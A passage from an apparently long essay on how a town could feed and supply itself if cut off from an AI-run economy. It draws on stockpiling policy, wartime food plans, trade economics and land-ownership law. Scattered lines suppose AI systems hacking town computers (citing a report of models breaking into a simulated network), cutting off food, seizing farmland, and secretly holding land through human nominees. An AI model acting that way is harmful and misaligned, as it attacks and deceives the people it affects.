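Crops need nitrogen, and farmers who get high yields usually buy it as fertilizer. At 100 kilograms a hectare, the town would use 130 tonnes a year. The town could make this from air, water and electricity, using only about 0.2 megawatts on average, but it would need high-pressure compressors and catalysts that a town workshop could not make. The simpler method is to grow clover, beans and other plants whose roots host bacteria that take nitrogen from the air. If a quarter of the land had to be planted with clover each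 year, the town would need about 1,730 hectares instead of 1,300.

Phosphate fertilizer is made from mined rock, and few communities have a deposit. However, adults excrete nearly all the phosphorus they eat, so a town that safely composted its sewage and spread it on the fields would lose little phosphorus. A stockpile of phosphate rock could replace those losses for decades.

Saving seed is easy with wheat, peas or potatoes but works badly with most modern maize, which is hybrid, so its offspring vary and tend to yield less. Seed companies also breed many varieties to do well with plenty of fertiliser. A community that expected to lose its fertiliser would do better to practise beforehand with hardier varieties and keep its own seed each year.

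The town could not make solar panels, but it would not need new ones for decades. Inverters, which convert a panel's output into the current household appliances use, often fail after 10 or 15 years, so the town would need several for every set of panels. A good mechanic can make a shaft or a bracket for a tractor, but not a fuel injector or a computer chip. The best tractor for an enclave may therefore be an old model that has no chips and is common enough that many scrapped tractors are available for parts.

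Software that needs a remote licence, like the village pump's, can stop working long before the machine it controls, so the town would need copies that run on its own computers. The town also has reason to keep hand-operated pumps and switches in case an AI breaks into those computers. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards off broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

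Medicines are the worst case, because many spoil within a few years and are very hard to make. A town of 10,000 might have 50 people with type 1 diabetes, who would die within weeks without insulin. Unopened insulin keeps for two or three years in a refrigerator. Small groups have occasionally made their own insulin. Eva Saxl, a refugee with diabetes in wartime Shanghai, and her husband used a borrowed laboratory and a medical textbook to extract it for her and other patients from the pancreases of slaughterhouse water buffalo. Most patients who need modern cancer drugs or new antibiotics could not count on similar local production.

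A small community can therefore make most of what spoils quickly, apart from medicines, and most of what it cannot make lasts for decades. A community that stored parts and panels and produced its own food, seed and fuel could probably live through a 20-year interruption, though some of its sick members would die. Permanent separation would require either a much larger population with its own factories or a way of life that needed far fewer machines.

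### Crop losses without industry

Farms keep producing when fertiliser and fuel run out, but they produce much less. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated the loss if a disaster, such as an extreme solar storm or a coordinated cyber-attack, destroyed electricity supply around the world. They studied wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which together provide 57% of the calories people eat. They started from maps of where these crops are grown and how much fertiliser, pesticide, irrigation and machinery farmers use. They then used a statistical model to relate yields to these inputs, after allowing for climate and soil.

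In the first year, farmers in the model can still run their machines, because existing diesel stocks would cover about a year of farm use. They have only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides and cannot use electric pumps for irrigation. From the second year, they have only manure, draft animals and water that flows without power.

| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
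|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do fairly well at first because they get nitrogen from the air. The losses are greatest where farming is most industrial. North America and Oceania lose almost half their output once stocks run out, and parts of central Europe lose up to 75%. Africa loses about 26% on average, but many African farms already have low yields because they use few inputs.

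If the 10,000-person town's yields fell by as much as predicted for wheat, its 1,300 hectares would feed only 5,200 people. Feeding everyone would take 2,500 hectares, or 5,200 hectares if yields fell by 75%. A community that calculated its land from today's harvests could therefore have a reasonably good first year of independence and be badly short of food in the second.

The real losses could be larger. Moersdorf and colleagues lacked good worldwide data on seed and farmers' knowledge, so their model leaves out the risk that hybrid seed runs out or that nobody remembers how to plough with oxen. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrial farming, put the loss at about 60%. The model also compares farms that use many inputs with farms that use few, and these differ in other ways, including their owners' wealth and market access. It performs poorly where yields are already low.

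A prepared enclave could do better than these farms. With its own generators, it could keep irrigating, and maize yields in the model depend more on irrigation than any other input. It could also fuel its tractors with canola and plant clover years ahead. The farmers in the model have to learn all this during an emergency, with one year's fuel left.

### Cuba after the Soviet Union

Until 1989, Cuba sold sugar to the Soviet Union at generous prices and received oil, fertiliser and food in return. The Soviet bloc accounted for more than four-fifths of Cuba's trade. When the bloc collapsed, Cuba's imports fell by about three-quarters in four years, while the United States kept up its trade embargo.

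Average food intake dropped from about 2,900 kilocalories a day in 1988 to about 1,860 in 1993, and adults lost around 5 kilograms each. About 50,000 people developed an illness that damaged their eyesight or nerves elsewhere in the body, partly because they were short of B vitamins. Rationing spread the shortage widely enough to prevent mass starvation.

Cuba had about 0.3 hectares of cropland per person, more than twice what a plant-based diet needs. But much of it grew sugar cane, and large state farms worked it with Soviet tractors. In 1993 the government broke up most of these farms into cooperatives, and in 1994 it let farmers sell surplus food at market prices. Farmers trained more oxen, and people in Havana planted vegetables in raised beds on vacant lots.

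Cuba's city gardens improved diets, but they mostly supplied vegetables, which contain few calories. Food intake recovered in the later 1990s, partly because the country earned money from tourism and could buy food again. Cuba still imports well over half of what it eats.

Some of this failure came from central planning, so a community of independent farmers might have adapted faster. It would still have had to replace cane with food crops, find seed and train animals while people were hungry. Standby farmland that grows an export crop in normal times has the same weakness unless its owners also keep seed and equipment for food crops.

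### Switzerland's Wahlen Plan

Switzerland had more warning. Before the Second World War, it produced about half its food and devoted much of its farmland to grass for dairy cattle. Friedrich Traugott Wahlen, an agronomist in the government's war-food office, spent years working out what each district could grow instead. He presented his plan in November 1940, after German and Italian forces had surrounded the country.

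The plan was to raise the area under crops from about 180,000 hectares to 500,000. For a population of just over 4 million, that would have been about 0.12 hectares per person, close to what a modern vegan diet needs. Farmers ploughed up meadows and switched from fodder to potatoes and grain. Towns planted parks and football pitches, companies had to grow food for their workers, and the government could order people to work on farms.

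Switzerland's cropped area reached about 350,000 hectares, and the country never had to ration potatoes, vegetables or fruit, which was very unusual in wartime Europe. But the share of its food that it grew rose only from about 52% to 59%, partly because average consumption fell from around 3,200 kilocalories a day to 2,200.

Switzerland imported the rest of its food. It bought its own merchant ships in 1941 and brought grain through Genoa, with the permission of both sides in the war. It depended on Germany for most of its coal, and sold Germany machinery and arms in return. Swiss farmers gave the country more time and better meals, but it still depended for food and fuel on neighbours that wanted something from it.

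Wahlen could also draw on a supply of farmers, horses and hand tools that rich countries no longer have. About a fifth of Swiss workers were in farming before the war, compared with 2 or 3% today. A similar plan now would have to start by training people to farm.

### What the Amish buy and sell

The Old Order Amish, a Christian group in North America, are probably the best-known example of people who live apart from modern technology. They drive horse-drawn buggies and do not connect their homes to the electricity grid. With other Amish groups they number about 400,000, and their population doubles roughly every 20 years.

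The Amish are far from self-sufficient. In many of their largest settlements, most households no longer farm for a living. The men build houses, make furniture or work in factories, and the families buy much of their food from shops. In northern Indiana, more than half of working-age Amish men had factory jobs in 2007, many of them making caravans and motorhomes. When sales collapsed in the financial crisis that followed, many lost their jobs.

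Amish farmers also buy diesel, steel, fertiliser and often hybrid seed, and they sell milk to ordinary dairy companies. Those companies require farms to chill milk quickly, so many Amish farmers use diesel engines to run refrigerated tanks. The Amish pay taxes and go to ordinary hospitals, often sharing the bills among church members. They rely on American courts and police to protect their land.

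Amish rules are mainly meant to keep the community close and limit its dependence on outsiders. Each church district, usually a few dozen families, decides which tools its members may use. It may allow a generator that a farmer owns and controls but forbid a connection to the power grid, and it may let him use a neighbour's telephone but not carry one. This judgement resembles the test for human-held equipment, although the Amish make it for religious and social reasons.

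These choices keep old skills in daily use. If fuel deliveries stopped, an Old Order farmer could keep ploughing with horses he had bred and trained, while his neighbours' tractors stood idle. But he would lose the engine that cools his milk, and the dairy company might stop collecting it. His family could drink some of the milk and make the rest into cheese, but he would have no income to pay the hospital or buy land for his children.

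## What reserves and self-supply cost

Food that keeps well is cheap to store. A year's wheat for one person, about 230 kilograms, costs $46 at $200 a tonne. Land, machinery and trained farmers cost much more to keep in reserve, and a community that stops trading altogether loses income on everything it used to buy.

### Switzerland's compulsory stocks

Swiss companies that import more than a set amount of an essential good, or are the first to sell it in the country, must keep some in reserve. The government decides what they store and for how long, but the companies own the goods. According to *Strategic stockpiling*, a page from the national supply office (FONES), they sell the oldest stock through their normal business and replace it, so little spoils. The state guarantees the companies' bank loans, and levies on imports or first sales cover their storage costs. Customers ultimately pay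 those levies in the price of bread or petrol, as FONES's *Report on Strategic Stockpiling 2023* (2023) explains.

The latest figures come from the same office (BWL in German), in its *Berichterstattung über die Aufsichtstätigkeit und die Garantiefonds der Pflichtlagerorganisationen* (2026). At the end of 2025, companies had to hold four months' supply of bread wheat, rice and cooking oil, three months' supply of sugar and coffee, and four and a half months' supply of petrol, diesel and heating oil. They held 160,000 tonnes of bread wheat, 15% more than the target.

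Switzerland's stockpiling system cost CHF 137.2 million in 2025, or about CHF 15 for each of its roughly 9 million residents. Food accounted for about CHF 7 of that. In 1995 the system cost CHF 43 per person, but Switzerland has since cut its stocks considerably, and lower interest rates have also reduced the cost.

Inspectors made more than 800 checks in 2025 and found 19 violations. No company holding stocks went bankrupt, and the state lost nothing on the loans it had guaranteed. Separating inspection from ownership may help, because the people who count the grain don't also sell it.

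Medicines are harder to keep in stock. Switzerland held 58 kilograms of one group of immunoglobulins, against a target of 375 kilograms. These antibodies, which doctors give to people with weak immune systems, had been so hard to buy that the office suspended the storage requirement for 2025. Because a shortage can make restocking this difficult, a country has to fill its store before one begins.

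The stocks also depend on other people's machines. FONES says that goods can't reach consumers without working roads, railways and computer networks, and that keeping separate transport in reserve would be disproportionate. If AI systems ran the warehouses and trains, Swiss companies could own four months' supply of wheat and be unable to deliver any of it. A town silo within walking distance would be safer, even if it cost more per tonne.

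In 2023 Switzerland's BWL proposed storing enough to feed the country for up to 12 months without food imports, at 2,300 kilocalories per person a day. BWL's *Änderung der Verordnung des WBF über die Pflichtlagerhaltung von Nahrungs- und Futtermitteln* (2023) put the extra cost at CHF 17 million a year, plus a one-time CHF 84 million for the goods. Per resident, that is about CHF 2 a year and a one-time CHF 9. The yearly cost includes gradual repayment of the CHF 240–280 million that companies would have to invest in new storage.

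Twelve months of cover would cost so little because the plan assumes that Swiss farms keep producing as usual. Farmers would also slaughter many pigs and chickens in the first two months, leaving more grain for people. If Swiss harvests failed too, the same stocks would run out much sooner.

Many respondents to the proposal thought a year without imports was very unlikely, according to the Swiss federal government's summary of the consultation. Most cantons supported larger stocks in principle, but at the end of 2025 the targets for staple foods were still three or four months' supply.

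### Finland's fund and China's granaries

Finland pays for its reserves through a state fund worth €2.1 billion, or about €370 per person. Most of the money is tied up in stockpiles, but the National Emergency Supply Agency can borrow up to €600 million for the fund with the government's permission. Finland aims to store about nine months' grain and five months' imported fuel. It also has stores of peat for fuel and a coal-fired power station (National Emergency Supply Agency, 2025), which provides standby capacity but still needs coal.

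The Finnish public pays for the fund through a fee on fuels and electricity. After allowing for inflation, the fee's yearly revenue has almost halved since the early 2000s while costs have risen, according to the national audit office's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025). A bill in Finland's parliament proposed raising the fee to bring in €91.9 million a year instead of about €36 million. The larger sum matches the fund's costs in 2023 and comes to about €16 per person.

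That figure probably understates the full cost, because Finland could have invested the €370 per person elsewhere. At a 4% return, it would have earned about €15 per person a year. The Swiss figure already includes payments to companies for the capital they tie up.

China has by far the largest grain reserves in the world. It keeps their exact size secret, but officials have said the stored wheat and rice could feed the country for more than a year. Xinhua's *China moves to strengthen food security across grain supply chain in 2026-2030* (2026) reports the reserves chief as saying that stocks are well above an international safety threshold of 17 to 18% of yearly use, or about two months' supply. China also harvested 715 million tonnes of grain in 2025, more than 500 kilograms per person.

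China's central government budgeted 131.66 billion yuan in 2025 for storing grain, cooking oil and other materials, or about 94 yuan ($14) per person. Local governments hold reserves of their own, so the full cost is higher.

| Country | Main stocks | Who pays | Yearly cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 3–4 months of staple foods, 4.5 months of most fuels | Customers, through prices | CHF 15 |
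| Finland | About 9 months of grain, 5 months of imported fuel | Users of fuel and electricity | €16, plus the return on €370 of capital |
| China | More than a year of wheat and rice, according to officials | Taxpayers | 94 yuan from the central budget |

Chinese officials say that state granaries lose less than 1% of their grain to pests, damp and other damage. Fraud may be a bigger problem. In 2021 the anti-corruption authorities began a nationwide campaign against dishonest buying, storage and selling of grain. In a typical fraud, a manager keeps old grain, records it as newly bought and pockets the subsidy for replacing it. There is no reliable public estimate of how much grain is missing or unfit to eat. A town that stored its own grain could inspect it directly instead of having to trust a distant granary's records.

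### Why merchants store less when the government stores more

A merchant who stores grain hopes to sell it at a high price in a shortage. Suppose wheat costs $200 a tonne, storing it for a year costs $20, and there is a 10% chance that a shortage will push the price to $600. On average, the merchant sells for 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 600 = $240 and makes a profit of $20.

If the government promises to release enough wheat to keep the price at $300 in a shortage, the merchant's average selling price falls to $210. That is less than the $220 he has spent, so he stops storing wheat. If merchants used to store 1,000 tonnes and the government's new store holds 1,000, the town has spent public money and is no safer. Merchants also stop storing wheat if they expect the government to cap prices or seize their stocks, even if it has no store of its own.

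Public reserves partly replace private ones, so a government has to build a larger reserve than the gap it wants to fill. Brian Wright and Jeffrey Williams analysed this problem for oil in *The Roles of Public and Private Storage in Managing Oil Import Disruptions* (1982). Switzerland reduces the problem by requiring companies to hold a fixed amount, although they may still keep less beyond that. Households are less likely than companies to respond to small changes in profit. Finland asks them to keep 72 hours of supplies, and *Finland is ready for the next crisis* (Ilomäki, 2025) recommends this policy to the rest of Europe.

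### Using a store to lower a cartel's prices

A stockpile may be worth having even if nobody ever cuts off the supply. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser showed in *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices* (1977) that a country can use a stockpile to weaken a cartel, a group of sellers that sets prices together. The paper came out a few years after the oil shock of 1973–74, but its reasoning also applies to AI-run food suppliers that act together.

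In an invented two-year example, people buy 100 − p units of food each year at a price of p, and the cartel produces the food at no cost. Without a stockpile, the cartel charges 50 and sells 50 units in both years because that earns it the most.

Now let the government buy food for its store after seeing the first year's price. If it puts away S units and releases them in the second year, the cartel can sell only 100 − S − p units at a price of p, and its best price falls to (100 − S) / 2. Working backwards from there gives the best choices for both sides:

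1. In the first year, the cartel charges about 53, slightly more than before, because the government is now buying too.
2. The government stores about 29 units.
3. In the second year, the cartel charges only about 35.

The government buys at 53 and releases at 35, a loss of about 520. But shoppers gain about 700 from the lower price in the second year, even after paying slightly more in the first. The country as a whole is therefore about 180 better off, although the store's own accounts would show only the loss.

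The cartel also gains, with its total income rising from 5,000 to about 5,290 because it sells more food over the two years. An AI-run supplier might therefore have no reason to oppose a modest public store, though it might oppose a mill or farm that could replace it as a supplier.

The government has to be willing to buy less if the price is too high. If it committed in advance to buying 29 units at any price, the cartel would charge about 65 in the first year, and the country would be about 650 worse off than with no store. A town filling its silo should therefore start early and buy when grain is cheap.

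### Keeping land in reserve

Standby capacity costs more than a silo because the land has other uses. A mostly plant-based diet takes about 0.13 hectares per person. At the earlier example's wheat-land rent of $300 a hectare, keeping that much land idle would cost $39 a year. If solar companies offered $5,000 a hectare, it would cost $650 a year. Grazing could recover a little of this, but the owner would also have to pay for seed, machinery and a crew that practised each year.

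Switzerland keeps some land in reserve by restricting construction on its best fields. Its cantons must together preserve at least 438,460 hectares suitable for crops, or about 480 square metres per resident. This is enough for a diet of wheat and a small amount of carrots at New Zealand's yields, but little more than a third of what a varied plant-based diet needs. The state pays little for the policy because most of the cost falls on landowners who could otherwise sell to builders.

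A more ambitious plan went to a national vote on 27 September 2026. It would have required Switzerland to produce at least 70% of its food within ten years, up from just under half now, according to the Swiss federal government's *Food Initiative*. Farmers would have had to grow more food for people and keep fewer animals. Both houses of parliament opposed the initiative, and the Senate considered it too extreme, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament rejects food initiative*.

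Every Swiss canton and 72.5% of voters rejected the food security initiative, on a turnout of about 47%, according to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026). The result leaves the compulsory stocks in place. It suggests that voters may reject a large change in farming and diet even in a country that has kept emergency stocks for generations. But it does not show how much people would pay for self-sufficiency alone, because the initiative also aimed to reduce meat production and protect groundwater.

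### The price of buying nothing from outside

Countries that want to be less dependent rarely try to make everything themselves. Campanella (2023), in *Economic Self-Reliance in a Leaderless World*, distinguishes autarky from self-reliance, which may cover only a few critical industries. A community that did want to stop trading entirely could estimate its loss with a formula that Costas Arkolakis, Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare published in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?* (2012):

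loss = 1 − d^(1/e)

Here d is the share of spending that goes to the community's own output, and e is the trade elasticity. The elasticity measures how readily buyers switch between local and outside goods when relative prices change. If e is 5, a 1% rise in the price of outside goods cuts spending on them by about 5% relative to spending on local goods.

Several standard models of trade lead to this formula, even though they differ about why people trade. The reasoning is short:

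1. People spend less on local goods if those goods are expensive compared with everything else they buy. In suitable units, d = (local price ÷ average price)^(−e).
2. Local pay rises and falls with the price of local goods. A resident's real income, meaning what her pay can buy, is therefore local price ÷ average price, which equals d^(−1/e).
3. If trade stops, residents buy only local goods. Then d = 1, and real income is also 1.
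4. Residents therefore keep 1 ÷ d^(−1/e) = d^(1/e) of their former income and lose the rest.

If a valley buys 90% of what it uses from outside, d is 0.1. At e = 5, it keeps 0.1^(1/5), or 63%, of its real income and loses 37%. The loss is larger if outside goods are harder to replace, which means a lower e:

| Share bought from outside | Loss at e = 2 | Loss at e = 5 | Loss at e = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
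| 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 29% | 13% | 7% |
| 90% | 68% | 37% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 37% |

Large countries make most of what they use, so they would lose much less from ending trade than a valley would. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare later estimated in *The US Gains from Trade* (2018) that trade is worth 2 to 8% of output to the United States.

The formula also applies to a community beside a fast-growing AI economy. As outside goods became cheaper, the valley might go from buying 90% of its needs from outside to buying 99%, and its loss from leaving that economy would rise from 37% to 60%. The valley would be no poorer on its own than before, but residents would give up more to live that way, which might make it harder to persuade their children to stay.

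The formula uses a single elasticity for all goods, although some essential goods have no substitute. Residents can replace imported furniture with a local carpenter's work, but a person with diabetes cannot replace insulin, so her loss from leaving would be far greater than 37% of income. The formula also counts everything people buy, including films and holidays, which nobody needs to make locally to survive.

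Most of the cost of full independence comes from trying to make things like tractors, medicines and chips, so an enclave that produced only its necessities could pay much less. If local wheat cost three times as much as wheat from outside, a person's yearly supply would cost $138 instead of $46. The extra $92 would be a small expense for most people in a rich country, although it would be much larger if machines bid up the price of land.

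### Japan's opening and Jefferson's embargo

Japan had almost no foreign trade for more than two centuries before it opened its ports in 1859. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (2005), Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown valued the goods Japan imported and exported after opening at the prices people had paid while the country was closed. They calculated that Japan, while closed, would have needed extra income of at most 8 to 9% of national output to afford what trade later provided.

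At e = 5, the formula gives a loss that large only if a country imports more than a third of what it uses, and Japan imported far less. Bernhofen and Brown calculated a maximum, so the true gain could be smaller, which may explain part of the difference. Japan may also have found it hard to make some of the goods it began to import, which would mean a lower elasticity.

In December 1807 President Thomas Jefferson stopped American ships from sailing to foreign ports, hoping to make Britain and France respect American shipping. Congress ended the embargo in March 1809. Douglas Irwin's *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (2005) uses monthly prices of traded goods to estimate that the embargo cost the United States about 5% of national output. Exports and shipping earnings had been worth about 13% of output before the embargo.

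If trade of 13% means that Americans imported 13% of what they used, the formula gives a loss of 2.7% at e = 5. It matches Irwin's 5% only if e is about 2.7. The embargo was sudden and left Americans little time to build new workshops, so the actual loss could well have been higher than the formula gives. But smuggling kept some trade going, so a complete closure would probably have caused a larger loss.

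These losses seem small partly because most Japanese and Americans at the time were farmers, who could still feed themselves when ships stopped arriving. A modern town that buys nearly all its food, power and equipment from outside would be much worse off. At Irwin's implied elasticity of 2.7, a community that bought 90% of its goods from outside would lose about 57% of its income instead of 37%.

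### When a small farm is worth its cost

A landowner can partly protect herself by farming a little of her land and leasing the rest. In the earlier comparison, a unit of land earned 10 if leased to machines and 1 if farmed by hand. An income of 1 is enough for one person. If she owns ten units and farms one, she earns 91 instead of the 100 she could earn by leasing them all, so the insurance costs her 9% of her land income.

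Let p be the chance each year of a cut-off, in which the tenants stop paying and nobody will sell her food. The farm costs her 9 in a year without a cut-off and gains her 1 in a year with one. If she cares only about average income, farming is worthwhile when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 9

which means that p must be above 90%. By this measure, almost nobody should farm.

The answer changes completely if she would starve without the farm. Let V be the value she places on staying alive, in the same units as her income. The condition becomes

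p × (V + 1) > (1 − p) × 9

and farming is worthwhile once p exceeds 9 / (V + 10). US government agencies value preventing a death at about $13 million, or roughly 150 times yearly national output per person. If she values her own life at 150 times her income, V is 15,000 and the threshold falls to 0.06%. A cut-off once in about 1,700 years would be enough to justify the farm.

That assumes the farm would certainly keep her alive. If the same AI systems that cut off her food could also seize her field or stop her tractor, the farm might fail just when she needed it. Let q be the chance that it still works in a cut-off. The threshold becomes 9 / (9 + q(V + 1)), with these results:

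| Chance that the farm still works | Yearly risk of a cut-off that justifies it | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.06% | 1,700 years |
| 50% | 0.12% | 830 years |
| 10% | 0.6% | 170 years |
| 1% | 5.7% | 18 years |

People who think separation protects nobody are in effect setting q close to zero. They could accept that a cut-off is quite likely and still reasonably refuse to pay for a farm. Someone who mainly fears neglect or a breakdown would set q much higher, and would find the farm good value even if a cut-off is unlikely.

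A stockpile should usually come first. A year's food is a one-time cost of 1 unit, and storing it might cost 0.1 a year, about a ninetieth of the farm's yearly cost. If the landowner has a year's food and only one cut-off in ten lasts longer than that, the farm saves her life a tenth as often as it would without the stockpile. A cut-off would then have to be about ten times as likely, or about 0.6% a year, to justify having the farm as well as the stockpile.

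Protection is much more expensive for someone who owns only one unit of land. He has to farm all of it to feed himself, which costs 90% of his land income. If he also values his life at 150 times his income, his threshold is about 0.6%, ten times the richer owner's. Valuing lives by income makes his survival seem less important than hers, which is a good reason not to base public policy on this part of the calculation.

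Rising rents would affect landowners and landless families very differently. If machines became twice as productive and a unit of land earned 20, an owner of ten units who farmed one herself would give up 19 out of 200, or 9.5% of her land income. That share would never exceed 10%, however high rents rose. A family without land would have to pay the full new rent for its plot, so it could afford the insurance only if it bought land before rents rose or if someone else paid.

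## Whether people could keep the land they own

A family that bought a field early would have to keep it for generations, even while outsiders offered far more than the family could earn by farming it. Native Americans faced similar pressure after 1887, when the United States began dividing their shared land into private plots. They lost about two-thirds of it in less than 50 years.

### How tribes lost 90 million acres

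Most tribes had held their reservations in common, so no member could sell a piece to an outsider. The General Allotment Act of 1887 let the president divide a reservation into individual plots, usually 40 to 160 acres (16 to 65 hectares), according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. Supporters thought private property would turn Native people into settled farmers. Many also wanted to open the land to settlers, railways and mines.

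Most of the loss, 60 million acres, came from the government's purchase of "surplus" land rather than from sales by individual owners. Once everyone had a plot, the government could negotiate to buy the rest of the reservation and sell it to settlers. On a hypothetical reservation of 500,000 acres with 2,000 members, plots of 80 acres each would take up 160,000 acres and leave 340,000 to sell. The government held the proceeds for the tribe, but Congress decided how to spend them. Tribes often lost their most productive land this way.

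The plots themselves had some protection at first, because the government kept the legal title for 25 years and the owner could not sell during that time. Congress soon weakened this rule. From 1902, heirs could sell inherited plots, and a single heir whom officials considered competent could demand the sale of the whole plot. From 1906, the interior secretary could end the protection early for any owner he judged competent, even without telling the owner. The land then became taxable, and many people lost their plots at auction over taxes they didn't know they owed.

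Other owners sold their land because they had no other way to support themselves. The 1887 law gave them no tools or training, and much of the land was unsuitable for crops. The reference publisher EBSCO adds that white buyers sometimes used intimidation or fraud.

The Indian Land Tenure Foundation puts the total decline at 90 million acres, from 138 million in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, and attributes 27 million acres of that loss to the later laws. Other counts differ slightly: EBSCO gives 52 million acres remaining, and the US National Library of Medicine's *1887* puts the loss at more than 86 million. By any of these counts, a permanent ban on private sales would have saved only about a third of the lost land, because the government disposed of most of it.

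Legal exemptions did not last either. The 1887 law left out the Cherokee, Creek, Choctaw and several other tribes, but Congress extended allotment to most of them within about a decade. The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache had a treaty under which they could give up land only if three-quarters of their adult men agreed. Congress took land without that many signatures, and in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had the power to override the treaty. A human reservation like the one Korinek and Stiglitz proposed could lose its protections in the same way if its residents had little influence over the legislature.

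### Land that owners cannot easily sell

Congress ended allotment in 1934 and extended federal protection of the remaining plots indefinitely. The losses largely stopped. The government now holds 66 million acres in trust for tribes and individuals, according to the Native Lands Advocacy Project's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations*. Owners generally need federal approval to sell or lease this land.

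Protecting farmland from buyers also makes it hard to borrow against. A bank accepts a farm as security because it can sell the farm if the farmer doesn't repay. If the law prevents that sale, the bank charges more or refuses the loan. A farmer who pays 12% interest instead of 6% on a $60,000 tractor loan pays an extra $3,600 a year, as much as the rent on 12 hectares of the wheat land in the earlier example. But if farmers can mortgage their land, they can also lose it to the bank, as happened to the founders of New Communities in Georgia.

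Inheritance can also split ownership into shares too small to live on. If each owner of a 160-acre plot leaves their share to four children, the plot has 256 owners after four generations, each with a share equivalent to about 0.6 acres. The owners may struggle to agree on a lease. Between 2012 and 2022, the federal government spent about $1.7 billion buying shares like these from willing sellers and returning them to tribes.

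In *Land Tenure and Agricultural Productivity on Indian Reservations* (1992), Terry Anderson and Dean Lueck tried to measure how much these restrictions reduced farm output. They estimated that trust land belonging to individuals produced 30 to 40% less per acre than unrestricted land on the same reservations, and that tribal trust land produced 85 to 90% less. Some of this gap is probably due to land quality, because settlers had taken much of the best land out of Native ownership.

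Outsiders can also end up farming land they cannot buy. The Native Lands Advocacy Project reports that non-Native farmers earned 87% of farm revenue on 75 reservations in 2017. That includes revenue from land they own within reservation borders, so only part of it comes from leased land. Still, a family with a protected field and no tractor may have little choice but to lease it out. Keeping farms in human hands by banning sales would therefore also require a lender that didn't require the land as collateral, such as the public agency that financed rural power lines in the 1930s.

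### Rules on who may buy a farm

Governments can also protect farms by restricting who buys them. In 1982, Nebraska's voters amended the state constitution to bar companies from owning farmland or running farms. The exceptions included family companies in which at least one family member lived on the farm or did its daily work and management.

This rule came close to requiring that farms be human-held, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2006 in *Jones v. Gale*. The court held that the rule favoured Nebraskans over other Americans, since someone in another state could hardly live on a Nebraska farm or work there every day. The US Constitution generally forbids states to discriminate against businesses from other states. A new ban would have a better chance in court if it treated all human farmers alike, wherever they lived, or if Congress authorised it.

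A company can also control a farm without owning it. American poultry companies typically own the chickens and supply the feed, while a farmer owns the barns and owes the bank for them. The farmer has to follow the company's instructions or risk losing the contract. An AI-run company could make similar contracts with wheat growers, who would still own their fields.

Foreign buyers have found ways around limits on buying farmland. Hungary barred foreigners and companies from buying farmland in 1994. Some foreign buyers, many of them Austrian, then used "pocket contracts". The buyer paid the Hungarian owner, used the land under a lease or similar right, and kept an undated sale contract to fill in once the ban ended. Hungary later cancelled many of these rights of use, but the European Union's highest court ruled that the cancellations broke EU rules on the free movement of capital.

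Buyers who are barred from owning land can use other people's names, as happened in California. A 1913 law aimed at Japanese immigrants barred them from buying farmland and limited their leases to three years. Many families put land in the names of their children, who were American citizens by birth, or held it through companies with white shareholders. California tightened the law in 1920, and courts eventually struck it down because it discriminated by race. An AI system could easily find people to hold land for it if it could pay them well. One of them could keep the land for himself, but a large secret mortgage would discourage him.

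More than half of American states restrict foreign ownership of farmland in some way, and federal law requires foreign buyers to report their purchases. In 2024 government auditors found errors in the federal records, including a large Chinese holding that officials had counted twice.

Shell companies make it even harder to know who owns a farm. From 2018, a company called Flannery Associates bought more than 50,000 acres of mostly farmland around an air force base in Solano County, California. Local officials and members of Congress spent years trying to find out who was behind it. In 2023 the buyers turned out to be Silicon Valley investors who wanted to build a city. They had broken no ownership ban, but an owner breaking one could have hidden the same way.

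Zoning avoids the problem of identifying owners because it restricts what anyone may do with the land. Oregon has protected farmland across the state from most building since the 1970s. In 2004 its voters passed a measure requiring governments to either compensate owners whose land had lost value under such rules or exempt them. Local governments could not afford the compensation, so they usually granted exemptions. Voters scaled the measure back in 2007, after owners had filed about 7,000 claims.

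Compensation would be even harder to afford if AI companies wanted the land. In the earlier example, a hectare was worth $7,500 for wheat and $125,000 for solar panels. A town that protected 1,300 hectares to feed 10,000 people would owe the landowners the difference, about $153 million, or $15,300 per resident.

Farmland zoning also doesn't determine whom a farm feeds. An AI-run company could buy protected fields and grow crops for fuel or industrial chemicals. Governments can override both ownership and zoning for a use they favour. The newsletter *Monitoring the Ohio Lame-Duck Session* (Oplinger, 2026) describes an early draft of an Ohio bill that would let utilities take private property for data centres. The draft had no bill number as of 19 November 2026.

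Switzerland combines several of these restrictions. With some exceptions, a buyer of farmland must intend to farm it personally, and the price can be at most 5% above the recent average for similar farms nearby. The $7,500 field could then sell for at most about $7,875, so the solar company could not openly outbid a farmer. The owner would get no compensation, and so would have a strong reason to accept a secret payment or campaign for repeal.

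### Laws that deny AI systems property

AI systems cannot own land in their own names anywhere in the United States, because current US law does not give them legal personhood, which is the ability to hold rights and duties. People and companies have it, which is why a company can own a field. Some states have also begun to rule out AI owners.

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to deny AI systems legal personhood, and that four states have enacted them: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The bans have little immediate effect, but they stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons later.

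The four laws differ in strictness. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) states that AI, animals and natural features "shall not be granted personhood". The Utah Legislature (2024) barred government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) explains that North Dakota's legislators removed a similar prohibition from their bill and only defined the word "person". Tennessee's 2026 law also defines "person" in the state's code to exclude AI and any type of machine, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy.

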